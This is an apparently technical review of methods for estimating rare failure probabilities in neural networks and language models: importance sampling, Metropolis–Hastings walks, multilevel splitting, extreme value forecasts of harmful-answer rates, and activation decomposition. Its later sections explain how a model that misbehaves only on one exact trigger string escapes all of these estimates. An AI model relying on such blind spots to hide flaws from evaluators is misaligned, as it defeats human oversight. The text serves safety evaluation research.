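Suppose a token at one position has an original probability of 1%, its score is 3 higher than that of every other token, and T = 1. Its probability rises to about 17%. Sampling this token multiplies the input's weight by 0.01/0.17, or about 0.06, while sampling any other token there multiplies it by about 1.19. The input's full weight is the product of the factors from all positions.

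### MHIS: walking towards high logits

ITGIS scores tokens one at a time, so it works poorly when tokens matter in combination. Wu and Hilton's example is a target logit that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. If each of those tokens is independently and equally likely to be any of 1,000, they match with probability one in a thousand. Averaged over the other position, every token contributes equally to the logit, so the average gradient that ITGIS uses does not favor any token.

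No other proposal with independent tokens would do well either. Such a proposal can make matches common only by favouring one token in both positions. If it gives that token a 99% chance in each, 98% of the draws match, but almost all of these are the same pair, which has a probability of only one in a million under D. The estimate will usually be near one in a million, a thousand times too low. This is the same missed-region problem in a language model's input space, since the draws miss most of the other matching pairs.

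Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, or MHIS, instead scores the input as a whole. With ℓ(x) for the logit of t on input x, its proposal is

R(x) = D(x) · exp(ℓ(x)/T) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can sample from this directly, because Z is a sum over every possible input. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm avoids the problem with a random walk:

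1. Start from a random draw from D.
2. Pick a position at random and compute the gradient of the target logit there. Draw a replacement token, favouring tokens that are likely under D and that the gradient suggests will raise the logit.
3. Let K(x′|x) be the chance of proposing the new input x′ from the current input x. Move to x′ with probability R(x′)K(x|x′) / [R(x)K(x′|x)], or with certainty if this ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise stay at x.
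4. Repeat, discard the early part of the walk (the burn-in), and record the inputs visited after that.

Z cancels in step 3 because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. In the long run, the walk visits each input with frequency proportional to R(x). Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks in parallel, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each, and recorded the next 2,048, which gives 65,536 inputs.

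The weights still need Z, since D(x)/R(x) = Z·exp(−ℓ(x)/T). But the average of exp(−ℓ(x)/T) over draws from R is exactly 1/Z, so the recorded inputs can supply it. Substituting this in, the estimate becomes

(sum of exp(−ℓ(x)/T) over the hits) / (sum of exp(−ℓ(x)/T) over all recorded inputs).

The largest terms in the denominator come from inputs with low target logits, which the walk tends to move away from. If it visits too few of them, the denominator is too small and the estimate is too high. Wu and Hilton found that how they estimated Z mattered little in practice, because most of the error came from other steps.

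In the matching-tokens example, once the last token is, say, "cat", MHIS computes the gradient at the previous position with "cat" in place, so the gradient can point towards a second "cat". The walk can find different matching pairs at different times, a pattern that no proposal with independent tokens can reproduce. Moving between pairs is difficult, though, because the walk changes one token at a time and has to pass through a mismatched pair with a low logit. It may therefore stay with one pair for a long time. ITGIS did better on the one-layer model and MHIS on the four-layer model, which fits Wu and Hilton's view that larger models depend more on interactions between tokens.

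The cross-entropy method is another way to find a proposal. It repeatedly draws samples, selects those that came closest to failing, and refits the proposal to favour similar inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies it to tasks on which language models are almost always right, and reports relative standard errors of about 1% for models with error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%. Naive sampling would need 10 million to 100 million runs to reach that precision. These error rates are still far above one in a billion, the bottom of Wu and Hilton's range.

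### Reweighting whole responses

The identity also applies when the query is fixed and the response is random. D(y) is then the probability that the model under test gives response y, computed by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Angell and colleagues draw responses from a second model that gives harmful answers more often. They weight each harmful response by D(y)/R(y), where R(y) is its probability under the second model, and count harmless responses as zero. The average over all draws estimates how often the model under test would answer harmfully.

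They report estimates of probabilities near 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, where naive sampling would produce 0.05 hits on average. Overall, their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the reference values came from 10,000 responses per query, which limits what the comparison can establish. At that sample size, a probability of 10⁻³ gives about ten hits, with a 95% interval for the probability of about 0.0005 to 0.0018, and a probability of 10⁻⁴ gives one hit on average.

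Angell and colleagues also left out the queries for which brute force found no harmful response, and they plotted every estimate below 10⁻⁶ as 10⁻⁶. A query with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ could enter the comparison only if brute force happened to find a harmful response, and the brute-force estimate would then be at least ten times too high. The results are good evidence down to about 10⁻³ and weaker evidence at 10⁻⁴. Their smallest estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for the model Phi-4 on one query, are unchecked.

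Such an estimate also applies only to the exact wording of the query. When Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each query, the probability of harm often shifted by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the probability for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ on the original query to 1.4 × 10⁻³ on the paraphrase most likely to produce harm.

Long responses make the weights harder to control. Suppose, for illustration, that the logarithm of D/R varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5 among the harmful responses, and that the tokens vary independently. Over 30 tokens, the standard deviation of the total is 0.5 × √30, or about 2.7, so weights typically differ from the median by a factor of about 15 in either direction. If the total is Gaussian, the relative variance of the weights is e^7.5 − 1, or about 1,800, and a relative error of 10%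 requires about 180,000 hits. The second model therefore has to stay close to the first on the harmful responses, and it has to be closer for longer responses.

### A walk through completions

Dorman and colleagues use a Metropolis–Hastings walk over responses, which avoids the need for a second model. They fixed one 16-token opening of a children's story and studied 100-token completions by TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters. Their score φ is the automated readability index:

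4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

It estimates the age of reader that a text suits, and 14 corresponds to a university student.

The walk targets a distribution proportional to D(y)·exp(λφ(y)), which gives more weight to hard-to-read completions as λ grows. At each step, it cuts the current completion at a random point and the model generates a new ending, so the ending's probability cancels in the acceptance ratio. The walk accepts the new completion with probability exp(λ(φ(new) − φ(old))), or with certainty if the new score is higher. An evaluator therefore needs the model's completions but not its weights or token probabilities.

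They raised λ in ten stages, so that each stage began near its target, and combined the samples from all stages with 200,000 ordinary completions. They treated the combined samples as draws from one mixture proposal. Each stage has its own unknown constant, like Z above, and the method finds all of them together by solving a set of equations. The ordinary completions help estimate the typical end of the distribution, which a strongly biased walk rarely visits.

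With roughly 400 million tokens per method, direct sampling left many intervals in the tail empty, while the walk filled them and reached densities orders of magnitude lower. Some of the most extreme completions repeated one syllable dozens of times to form one very long word, and the model gave this text a high probability.

When Dorman and colleagues compared estimates from the full walks with estimates from the first half, some values in the tail changed by nearly their own size. They conclude that the tail estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude but could change substantially with longer walks. They had already discarded stages that failed a test of whether parallel walks agreed, and had capped the score at 15 because the walk tended to get stuck on a few extreme completions. They also warn that a property which is zero on almost every completion can't guide the walk, which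 then needs a stand-in score that rises smoothly as a completion gets closer to the property.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs a graded score from the start. Let s(x) be the score and s(x) ≥ τ the target event, and choose levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = τ. An input cannot reach one level without also reaching those below it, so the probability factorises:

Pr[s ≥ τ] = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)].

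For a standard Gaussian, the levels 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26, 4.75, 5.20, 5.61 and 6.00 give nine factors of 0.1, whose product is 10⁻⁹.

Estimating a probability of 0.1 from 1,000 independent draws has a relative variance of 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. When independent estimates are multiplied, their relative variances roughly add. Nine such levels, which together reach a probability of 10⁻⁹, therefore have a relative variance of about 0.081, or a relative error of about 28%. This takes 9,000 draws, while naive sampling needs about 12 billion for the same accuracy. In general, if p = 10^(−K), a relative error of 10% takes about 900K² draws in total. Going from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁸ raises the total from about 73,000 to about 290,000, while naive sampling would need a billion times more draws than before.

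These figures assume independent draws at every level, and *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), which applies splitting to other kinds of network, likewise claims an unbiased estimate only for this ideal case. The difficulty is that nobody can draw directly from the inputs that score above L₁. The standard procedure recycles the ones it has:

1. Draw N inputs from D and score them.
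2. Set the next level at the score that the top tenth reaches, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
4. Move each copy with a number of Metropolis–Hastings steps that preserve D, rejecting any step that would take the score below the current level.
5. Return to step 2 until the level reaches τ, then multiply the fractions.

After step 3, the 1,000 inputs are copies of only 100, about ten of each. If the moves in step 4 are too small or the walk rejects most of them, the copies stay close together and add little information to the next level's estimate. If each level held only the equivalent of 100 independent draws, its relative variance would be 0.09, and the error over nine levels would rise from 28% to about 90%. More steps make the copies more independent, but each step runs the network once. With 1,000 steps per copy, the eight later levels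 would take 8 million runs instead of 8,000.

The procedure can also drop an entire region of inputs. If one group of inputs scores well at the early levels and a larger group matches it only near τ, the early cuts may remove the larger group. The estimate will then be too low, and repeated runs may all give similar estimates.

### Splitting on image classifiers

Webb and colleagues credit splitting to Kahn and Harris's 1951 work on how particles pass through material. They applied it to neural networks and added a stopping rule, because the levels would otherwise keep rising forever if the probability of a violation were exactly zero. Their algorithm stops and returns zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, which was e^(−250), or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, in one experiment.

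Their first test used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already established that the network can violate 172 of the 500 properties tested and cannot violate the other 328. Using 10,000 inputs per level, 1,000 Metropolis–Hastings steps and keeping the top tenth of inputs at each level, splitting found a violation for all 172 and returned zero for all 328. Naive sampling with 10 billion inputs missed the 8 rarest violations. A splitting run usually took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for a naive run.

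For image classifiers, Webb and colleagues used a uniform input distribution over all versions of a given picture in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε. The target event was a change in the predicted class, and the score was the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the right one. They tested a network with two hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and a network with about 2 million parameters on CIFAR-100, which has more classes.

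| Test | Inputs per level | Naive comparison | Naive time per estimate | Splitting time per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car collisions | 10,000 | 10 billion inputs | 3 minutes | 3 seconds |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 5 billion inputs | 20 minutes | A few minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | 300 | 5 million inputs | About an hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

The two methods agreed closely when the event was common enough for naive sampling. The number of steps mattered more for larger inputs. On MNIST, 250 steps gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy, while CIFAR-10, with about four times as many input values, needed more. Keeping too many survivors at each level biased the estimates. For events too rare for naive sampling, the only evidence is that 30 repeated runs barely differed and that the estimates stabilized as the number of steps increased. A method that missed the same region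 every time would also produce both results.

Webb and colleagues had dismissed importance sampling for this task because it scales poorly with the number of input dimensions, due to the multiplied weights described above. Splitting has no weights to multiply, but more dimensions still make it less efficient because its walk has more directions to explore.

They also used the estimates to study a network as it was trained to be robust to changes of up to ε = 0.1. Violations at ε = 0.2 became rarer during training, but robustness at ε = 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the data. A test that only checks whether a violation exists could not have measured that change.

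### Splitting on prompts and partial responses

Splitting is harder to apply to text than to images because there is no obvious way to make a small change to a prompt. In RARETRAP, Eshra and colleagues generate each 40-token prompt from a Gaussian vector with 200 entries and make small changes to the vector, which may replace a few words of the prompt or none. They then apply splitting with a score such as response length.

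RARETRAP starts with 200 prompts. If at least 20 show the event, it reports the fraction that did and stops. It stopped there in 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models. Otherwise it continues to 1,000 prompts, keeps the top 100, and generates 900 new ones at each further level. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the levels were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. Multiplying three factors of 0.1 by the final fraction of 0.335 gave an estimate of 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ from 3,700 prompts.

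With independent draws, the relative error of that estimate would be about 17%, compared with about 90% for naive sampling with the same number of prompts. The real error is probably larger, because each survivor starts a chain of only about ten prompts, and successive prompts in a chain can be very similar. The two commercial models ran with their providers' default random sampling rather than greedy decoding, so their estimates reflect randomness in the responses as well as in the prompts.

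Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with naive sampling in four configurations. In each, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval for naive sampling. They claim accuracy only in the range these comparisons cover and state that the method is not validated for substantially lower probabilities. The smallest estimates in their main results are a few in ten thousand. Adding levels would in principle reach rarer events, but errors from correlated draws add up with every level. Ties also cause bias. If 130 of 1,000 responses reach a level because several have the same length, the formula still multiplies by 0.1 instead of 0.13.

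When the randomness is in the response, splitting can be applied to unfinished text. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* describes a method that periodically shifts samples towards partial responses that look more likely to end in the target event. It draws every continuation from the original model, so it doesn't need a trained proposal. Copies of a partial response diverge as the model adds random tokens, so they don't need the small corrective moves that prompts do. The method does need a way to tell early which partial responses are promising.

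### The need to find an example

Every method in this section gives a positive estimate only if it finds at least one case of the target event, which may be an input, a response or, in the splitting method of Parulekar and Liu, an activation vector. Wu and Hilton point out that, for methods that search over inputs, this makes the task at least as hard as red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail. Conversely, any red-teaming method can be used for importance sampling if its user can compute the weights. Because of this connection, training a network to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, which means finding bad inputs and training on them.

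A successful search gives the evaluator failures to inspect as well as an estimate. An unsuccessful search is hard to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains an exact eight-word phrase, and including seven of the words has no effect on any logit or score. The gradient then gives no direction, the walk has no rising score to follow, and no splitting level separates a near miss from an ordinary prompt. All these methods would return zero, as they would for a model without the flaw.

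In a clearer example from Wu and Hilton, a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces one particular hash is computationally infeasible. Partial matches don't help the search, because changing a single token scrambles the whole string again. Yet the probability of that hash is easy to estimate without running the model, because the output bits behave like 256 fair coin flips, which gives about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

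## Extrapolating from the most extreme scores observed

Extrapolation can estimate the probability of an event without finding an example of it, which importance sampling and splitting cannot do. The evaluator records a continuous score for every run, measures how quickly scores become rarer toward the top of the observed range, and extends that trend to a threshold that no run has reached. Hydrologists use much the same method to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

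### The distribution of scores above a high threshold

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and tails, supplies a formula for the trend. Choose a high threshold u, keep only the scores above it, and let y be a score's excess, the amount by which it exceeds u. For a wide class of distributions, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem shows that the excesses approach a generalised Pareto distribution as u rises:

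Pr[excess > y] ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ determines the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ determines how the tail decays. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), so each equal increase in y divides the probability by the same factor. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavier and falls only as a power of y. When ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than −σ/ξ. Multiplying the formula by the fraction of scores above u gives the probability of a score above u + y, so the evaluator only has to estimate σ and ξ.

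The theorem requires the scores to be independent draws from one distribution, and the forecast must be about inputs drawn the same way. The tail must also be regular, which rules out, for example, any distribution whose highest value has a positive probability. Strictly, this excludes every language model with a limited prompt length, since it has finitely many prompts and one of them gets the highest score. In practice, the evaluator assumes that the formula holds well enough between her threshold and the level she cares about, but the theorem does not establish how high the threshold has to be.

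### From 10,000 scores to one in a million

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 scores, 100 of which are above 8, and the fitted scale is 0.5. She wants the probability of a score above 12, an excess of 4 over the threshold of 8. If the shape is 0, the estimate is 0.01 × e⁻⁸, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. If the shape is 0.1, the estimate is 0.01 × 1.8⁻¹⁰, or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is about eight times as high.

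| Shape | Probability of a score above 12 |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.2 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

The standard error of the fitted shape ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k for k excesses. Zhou (2026) uses this classical result to plan sample sizes in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*. With 100 excesses, the standard error is about 0.1, so a 95% interval around a fitted shape of 0 covers every shape in the table. The table holds the scale at 0.5, but a refit would lower the scale as the shape rose, which would narrow the range somewhat. Even so, the large-sample formulas give a typical error of about a factor of 12 in either direction.

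The sensitivity to the shape grows quickly with distance. For a small shape ξ, the logarithm of the formula is about −z + ξz²/2, where z = y/σ, which is 8 here. An error of δ in the shape therefore multiplies the estimate by roughly e^(δz²/2), and going twice as far out quadruples the exponent. More data reduces the error slowly. A million scores with 10,000 excesses would bring the typical error down to about 25%, compared with about 55% for naive sampling with the same million runs. This advantage depends on the tail having the assumed form.

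Zhou's experiments show how easily sampling error in the estimated shape can be mistaken for a real effect. The experiments measured the toxicity of a small language model's completions, with and without random noise added to the model's input. With 2,000 prompts, which gave 100 excesses above the 95th percentile, adding noise appeared to raise the shape from 0.69 to 0.97, and both fits passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the two shapes were 0.907 and 0.916.

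Even those values depended on the scale of measurement. The toxicity score is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and clearly toxic completions pile up just below that limit. For one model, Zhou estimated a shape of 1.21 with the threshold at the 95th percentile and −1.01 at the 99th. Replacing each score s with log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit, changed the second figure to −0.18. After this correction, one pair of models still seemed to differ in shape at the 97th percentile, but not at the other four thresholds tested.

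*Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (Junike and Oesting, 2025) tests how far a fit can be trusted in easier conditions, using the size of the pricing error of a network that prices financial options. Junike and Oesting knew this error was bounded, so they could rule out a positive shape in advance. From 100,000 test contracts, they estimated a 0.26% probability that the error exceeds a third of a cent, and the true figure was 0.25%. Their estimates stayed accurate down to a probability of 0.01% and became unreliable below it. About ten of the 100,000 contracts lie beyond that level, so the estimates became unreliable within the range of the observed data.

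### Forecasting the riskiest query

Jones and colleagues avoid estimating the shape by assuming that it is zero. They convert each query's elicitation probability p, its chance of producing the behaviour, to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

This score has no upper limit, so the pile-up at 1 is less of a problem. They assume that in the upper tail, the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above ψ is a linear function of ψ, aψ + b, and they fit a and b to the ten highest scores by least squares. Setting the fraction to 1/n gives −(ln n + b)/a, the score that one query in n exceeds. They use this as their forecast of the highest score among n deployment queries.

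Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by a constant. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, so the constant is two thirds. Two more tenfold increases take it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%.

The theory allows values of the shape parameter other than zero, and the main argument for zero is an analogy. Language models' loss falls as a power law in the computation spent on training, and drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation. Support for the assumption therefore comes mostly from how well the forecasts perform.

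For misuse, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances and measured the probability of a harmful answer. In most tests, this meant a specific sentence or keyword. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast risk in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and up to 500,000 for the chance of at least one harmful response. Their comparison method fits a Gaussian to all the scores, so it relies on typical queries. Wu and Hilton's activation method, which fits a Gaussian to logit differences, is similar. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

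| Forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Gaussian fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Fraction of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The error of 0.8 in the second row is a factor of about six. The first row averages very uneven results. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of those forecasts came within a factor of ten. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The line underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the Gaussian.

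The forecasts reach at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of queries but had no ground truth at that scale. They drew evaluation and deployment queries from the same distribution. They also note that the result depends on which ten queries happen to score highest.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates the forecast error into three parts. The first is noise in the top scores, which usually raises the forecast and would remain even if the tail were exactly straight. With ten scores and a deployment 100 times larger than the evaluation, the average forecast on a straight tail matches the expected maximum of a deployment 4.6 times larger than the real one. The second arises because the tails of Gaussian, power-law and bounded scores curve on this plot, and its sign depends on the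 tail. The third appears when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of input that the evaluation lacked, and it always lowers the forecast.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had generated their misuse queries for each substance from a single instruction, so their queries were probably more alike than those real users write, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

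### Extrapolating from models that fail more often

Pernice and Aranguri, in the 2026 post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, keep the prompt fixed and extrapolate across models. They start with the model of interest, Qwen 3 4B, and a variant that seldom refuses harmful requests. At each token they mix the two models' logits:

logits(α) = α × (original) + (1 − α) × (variant).

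At α = 1 this is the original model and at α = 0 it is the variant. They found that the logarithm of the rate of harmful answers is roughly linear in α wherever the rate is below 50%. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and lower α in steps of 0.05, drawing ten responses at each value, until at least half are harmful.
2. Go back towards α = 1, drawing between 13 and 100 responses at each value, and stop when none is harmful.
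3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the measured rates.
4. Read off the line at α = 1.

The line would be nearly exact if a model could give only two responses, each a single token. The difference between their logits would then be linear in α, and so would the log-odds of the harmful response. When that response has a small probability, its log-probability almost equals its log-odds. Real responses have many tokens and many possible wordings, and Pernice and Aranguri state that the relation is empirical and may break down in other settings.

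The extrapolation could fail if a model produces harmful answers by two routes. Suppose the rate of the first is 50% at α = 0.4 and falls tenfold with every further 0.1, reaching 5 × 10⁻⁷ at α = 1, while the second has a rate of 10⁻⁵ at every α. With 100 responses per value of α, we could only measure rates down to about 1%, so we would be unlikely to detect the second route. The line would give 5 × 10⁻⁷ at α = 1, about 20 times too low.

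Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, using only those on which the original model gave no harmful answer in 100 tries. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher estimate to a random prompt that produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 tries than to a random prompt that produced none. Their method matched naive sampling with 20 times fewer responses when it used 100 responses at every α, and with 28 to 30 times fewer when it used the low-compute search in step 1. It also beat importance sampling with the variant as the proposal.

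AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so the 30-fold saving applies to ranking prompts by risk, not to the accuracy of the probabilities. The method also requires a variant on which the failure is common.

### A network that fails on one exact string

All these forecasts assume that ordinary scores contain information about the extreme ones. The hardest case for that assumption is a network that misbehaves only on one exact string. Suppose model A is safe, and model B is identical except that it misbehaves on one string, which has probability 10⁻⁹ under the input distribution. A sample of 10,000 inputs contains that string with probability about 10⁻⁵. If the string is absent, A and B produce the same scores. Any rule that forecasts from scores must therefore give both models the same forecast in at least 99,999 out of 100,000 evaluations.

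If misbehaviour means a score above 20, a fit to the 10,000 scores from before with shape 0 gives a probability of 3.8 × 10⁻¹³, which is about 2,600 times too low for B. Shape 0.1 gives 4.8 × 10⁻⁸, which is about 48 times too high. Both estimates would be the same for A, so an accurate estimate for B could only be luck. Ten billion deployment inputs would contain the string about ten times.

Schwarzer and Niekum prove a related result for when deployment differs slightly from evaluation. The two distributions can be arbitrarily close by standard distance measures, yet the score that one input in N exceeds can differ between them by any amount if N is large enough. A good match on typical inputs therefore does not show that the tails match.

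A forecaster can reply that exact triggers are unusual. Many failures have near misses, such as a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past a model's refusals) that almost works, and these raise the score before a failure occurs. That is a fair defence of the method for such failures, but the evaluator can't tell from the scores which kind she faces. She could instead add an allowance for unseen kinds of input. After 10,000 runs without such an input, the 95% upper limit on their total probability is 3 × 10⁻⁴. This limit is valid, but it is the same as the naive sampling limit and about 90 times the original forecast of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶.

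She could also look for a better score. The mixed models of Pernice and Aranguri would help if the variant misbehaved without the trigger string, but someone who doesn't know about the trigger has no obvious way to build such a variant. Removing refusals wouldn't necessarily affect the trigger.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make forecasts more accurate. They repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small evaluation part and a large deployment part, forecast the results on the second from those on the first, and fine-tune the model to reduce the error. In one test, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were unusually strong attacks that a small evaluation set would probably miss. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while correcting the forecasts without changing the model reduced it by a factor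 of less than 6. Training also made the worst leaks far less likely. But the training data included the strong attacks. It would almost certainly not include an undiscovered trigger, so the training would not target the model's response to that string.

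## Estimating a rare output by treating parts of the activations as independent

Some rare events are combinations of less rare ones, and an evaluator who knows the parts can estimate the probability of each separately. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe detector that labels an output as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold. Each condition holds on one input in a million, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Naive sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to produce one catastrophe. Estimating the probability of each condition takes about a million runs, or three million in total.

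Three million runs give only a rough magnitude. Each condition produces one hit on average, but there is a 37% chance that it produces none, which makes the estimated product zero. The estimate is therefore nonzero only about a quarter of the time. With 100 million runs per condition, the relative error is 10% for each factor and about 17% for the product. Naive sampling would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ runs for the same accuracy.

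The estimate also depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. Suppose that one input in a billion contains a phrase that makes all three hold. The true probability of a catastrophe is then about 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher than the estimate. The phrase raises the probability of each condition by only 0.1%, too little to detect with these budgets. The evaluator therefore has to establish independence by examining the detector, the model and the input distribution. The Alignment Research Center expects the structure of real networks to be far more complicated than three independent conditions.

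### The presumption of independence

Often nobody knows whether two quantities are related. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose a default for such cases. With no information about how X and Y are related, estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y].

For two events X and Y, this means multiplying their probabilities. The estimate should be revised if someone later notices a connection between them.

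Mathematicians use this reasoning to estimate how many twin primes (pairs of primes x and x + 2) there are up to a large number N. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so treating x being prime and x + 2 being prime as independent events gives about N/(ln N)² pairs. The events are mildly dependent, because if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The same reasoning gives about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes x and x + 1, but this estimate is badly wrong. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

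Christiano and colleagues distinguish two reasons to doubt an estimate of this kind. A range may, by chance, contain a few more or fewer twin primes than expected. Someone may also find an overlooked connection that changes the answer completely. The calculated probabilities account only for chance, so they cannot serve as an error bar.

The choice of what to treat as independent can change the estimate by orders of magnitude. Wu's thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids, in which every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit once. A random filling satisfies any one of these 27 constraints with probability 9!/9⁹, or about 0.0009. Treating all 27 as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 grids. Filling the boxes correctly first, and then treating the 18 row and column constraints as independent,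 gives about 15,000, still far below the true number of about 7 × 10²¹.

Most of the second error comes from ignoring that when the boxes and two of the three rows that cross them are valid, the third row must be valid too. A more careful estimate starts with the number of ways to fill three rows so that the rows and their boxes are all valid, which is about 9.5 × 10¹¹, and then treats only "all the rows are valid" and "all the columns are valid" as independent. This gives about 6.66 × 10²¹, within 1% of the exact count.

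### Fitting a Gaussian to the logits

Wu and Hilton applied this kind of reasoning to the final layer of a language model. In their approach, which they call activation extrapolation, they fit a simple distribution to sampled activations or logits and calculate the rare probability from the fit.

Their simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference, is a baseline for the others. On each sampled input, it records the logit of the target token t minus the highest logit. It then fits a Gaussian to these differences and calculates the probability that the difference reaches zero, where t becomes the top token. If the mean is −12 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is six standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate is Q(6), or about 10⁻⁹. Wu and Hilton actually use a closely related formula with constants fitted to known probabilities.

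This estimate is very sensitive to the fit. If the standard deviation is 2.2 instead of 2, the probability is 25 times higher. The real differences also may not be Gaussian in the tail. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, Hilton (2025) says that the Gaussian fits matched the bulk of the distribution but not the tails. He and Wu found that most of the benefit came from dividing the activation into two pieces, so they kept doing that without fitting a Gaussian.

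### Quadratic logit decomposition

The resulting method is Quadratic Logit Decomposition, or QLD. For a target token t, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the final activation vector for each. In Wu and Hilton's models, this vector has 512 entries.
2. Whiten the vectors. This means subtracting their average and changing coordinates so that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
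3. Find the shortest accepting vector, which is the point closest to the origin of the whitened space where t has the highest logit. Call its direction d.
4. Split each whitened vector into a part a that points along d and a part b at right angles to d.
5. Combine every a with every b to get n² synthetic vectors a + b, and report the fraction for which t has the highest logit.

If the whitened activations were Gaussian, their density would fall with distance from the origin, so the shortest accepting vector would be the most likely activation to produce t. The vector d is therefore a natural direction to single out. Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated, but step 5 requires the stronger condition that they are independent, and for this QLD relies on the presumption of independence.

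With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion combinations, too many to check one at a time. But a varies only along a single line. For a fixed b, every logit changes linearly as a moves along this line, so t has a higher logit than another given token on one side of some cutoff. The values of a for which t has the highest logit therefore form a single interval. The program sorts the n values of a once. For each b, it then computes the ends of the interval and finds their places in the sorted list, which takes about 16 steps per end. The total work grows almost in proportion to n, even though the method counts n² combinations.

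### How many runs the split saves

QLD saves the most runs when a and b contribute about equally to the event. Suppose a and b are independent, and t is the top token exactly when a lies in a region of probability α and b lies in a region of probability β. Then the probability of the event is p = αβ, and QLD's estimate is the product of two observed fractions. The rarer condition roughly determines how many runs QLD needs.

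- If a alone decides the outcome, then α = p and β = 1. QLD needs about 1/p runs, the same as naive sampling.
- If the parts contribute equally, then α and β are both √p, and QLD needs about p^(−1/2) runs.
- If α = p^(4/9) and β = p^(5/9), QLD needs about p^(−5/9) runs.

For p = 10⁻⁹, these come to a billion, about 32,000, and 100,000 runs, so a modest imbalance is still manageable. As in the three-conditions example, these numbers of runs produce only about one hit on the rarer condition, so a precise estimate needs perhaps a hundred times as many.

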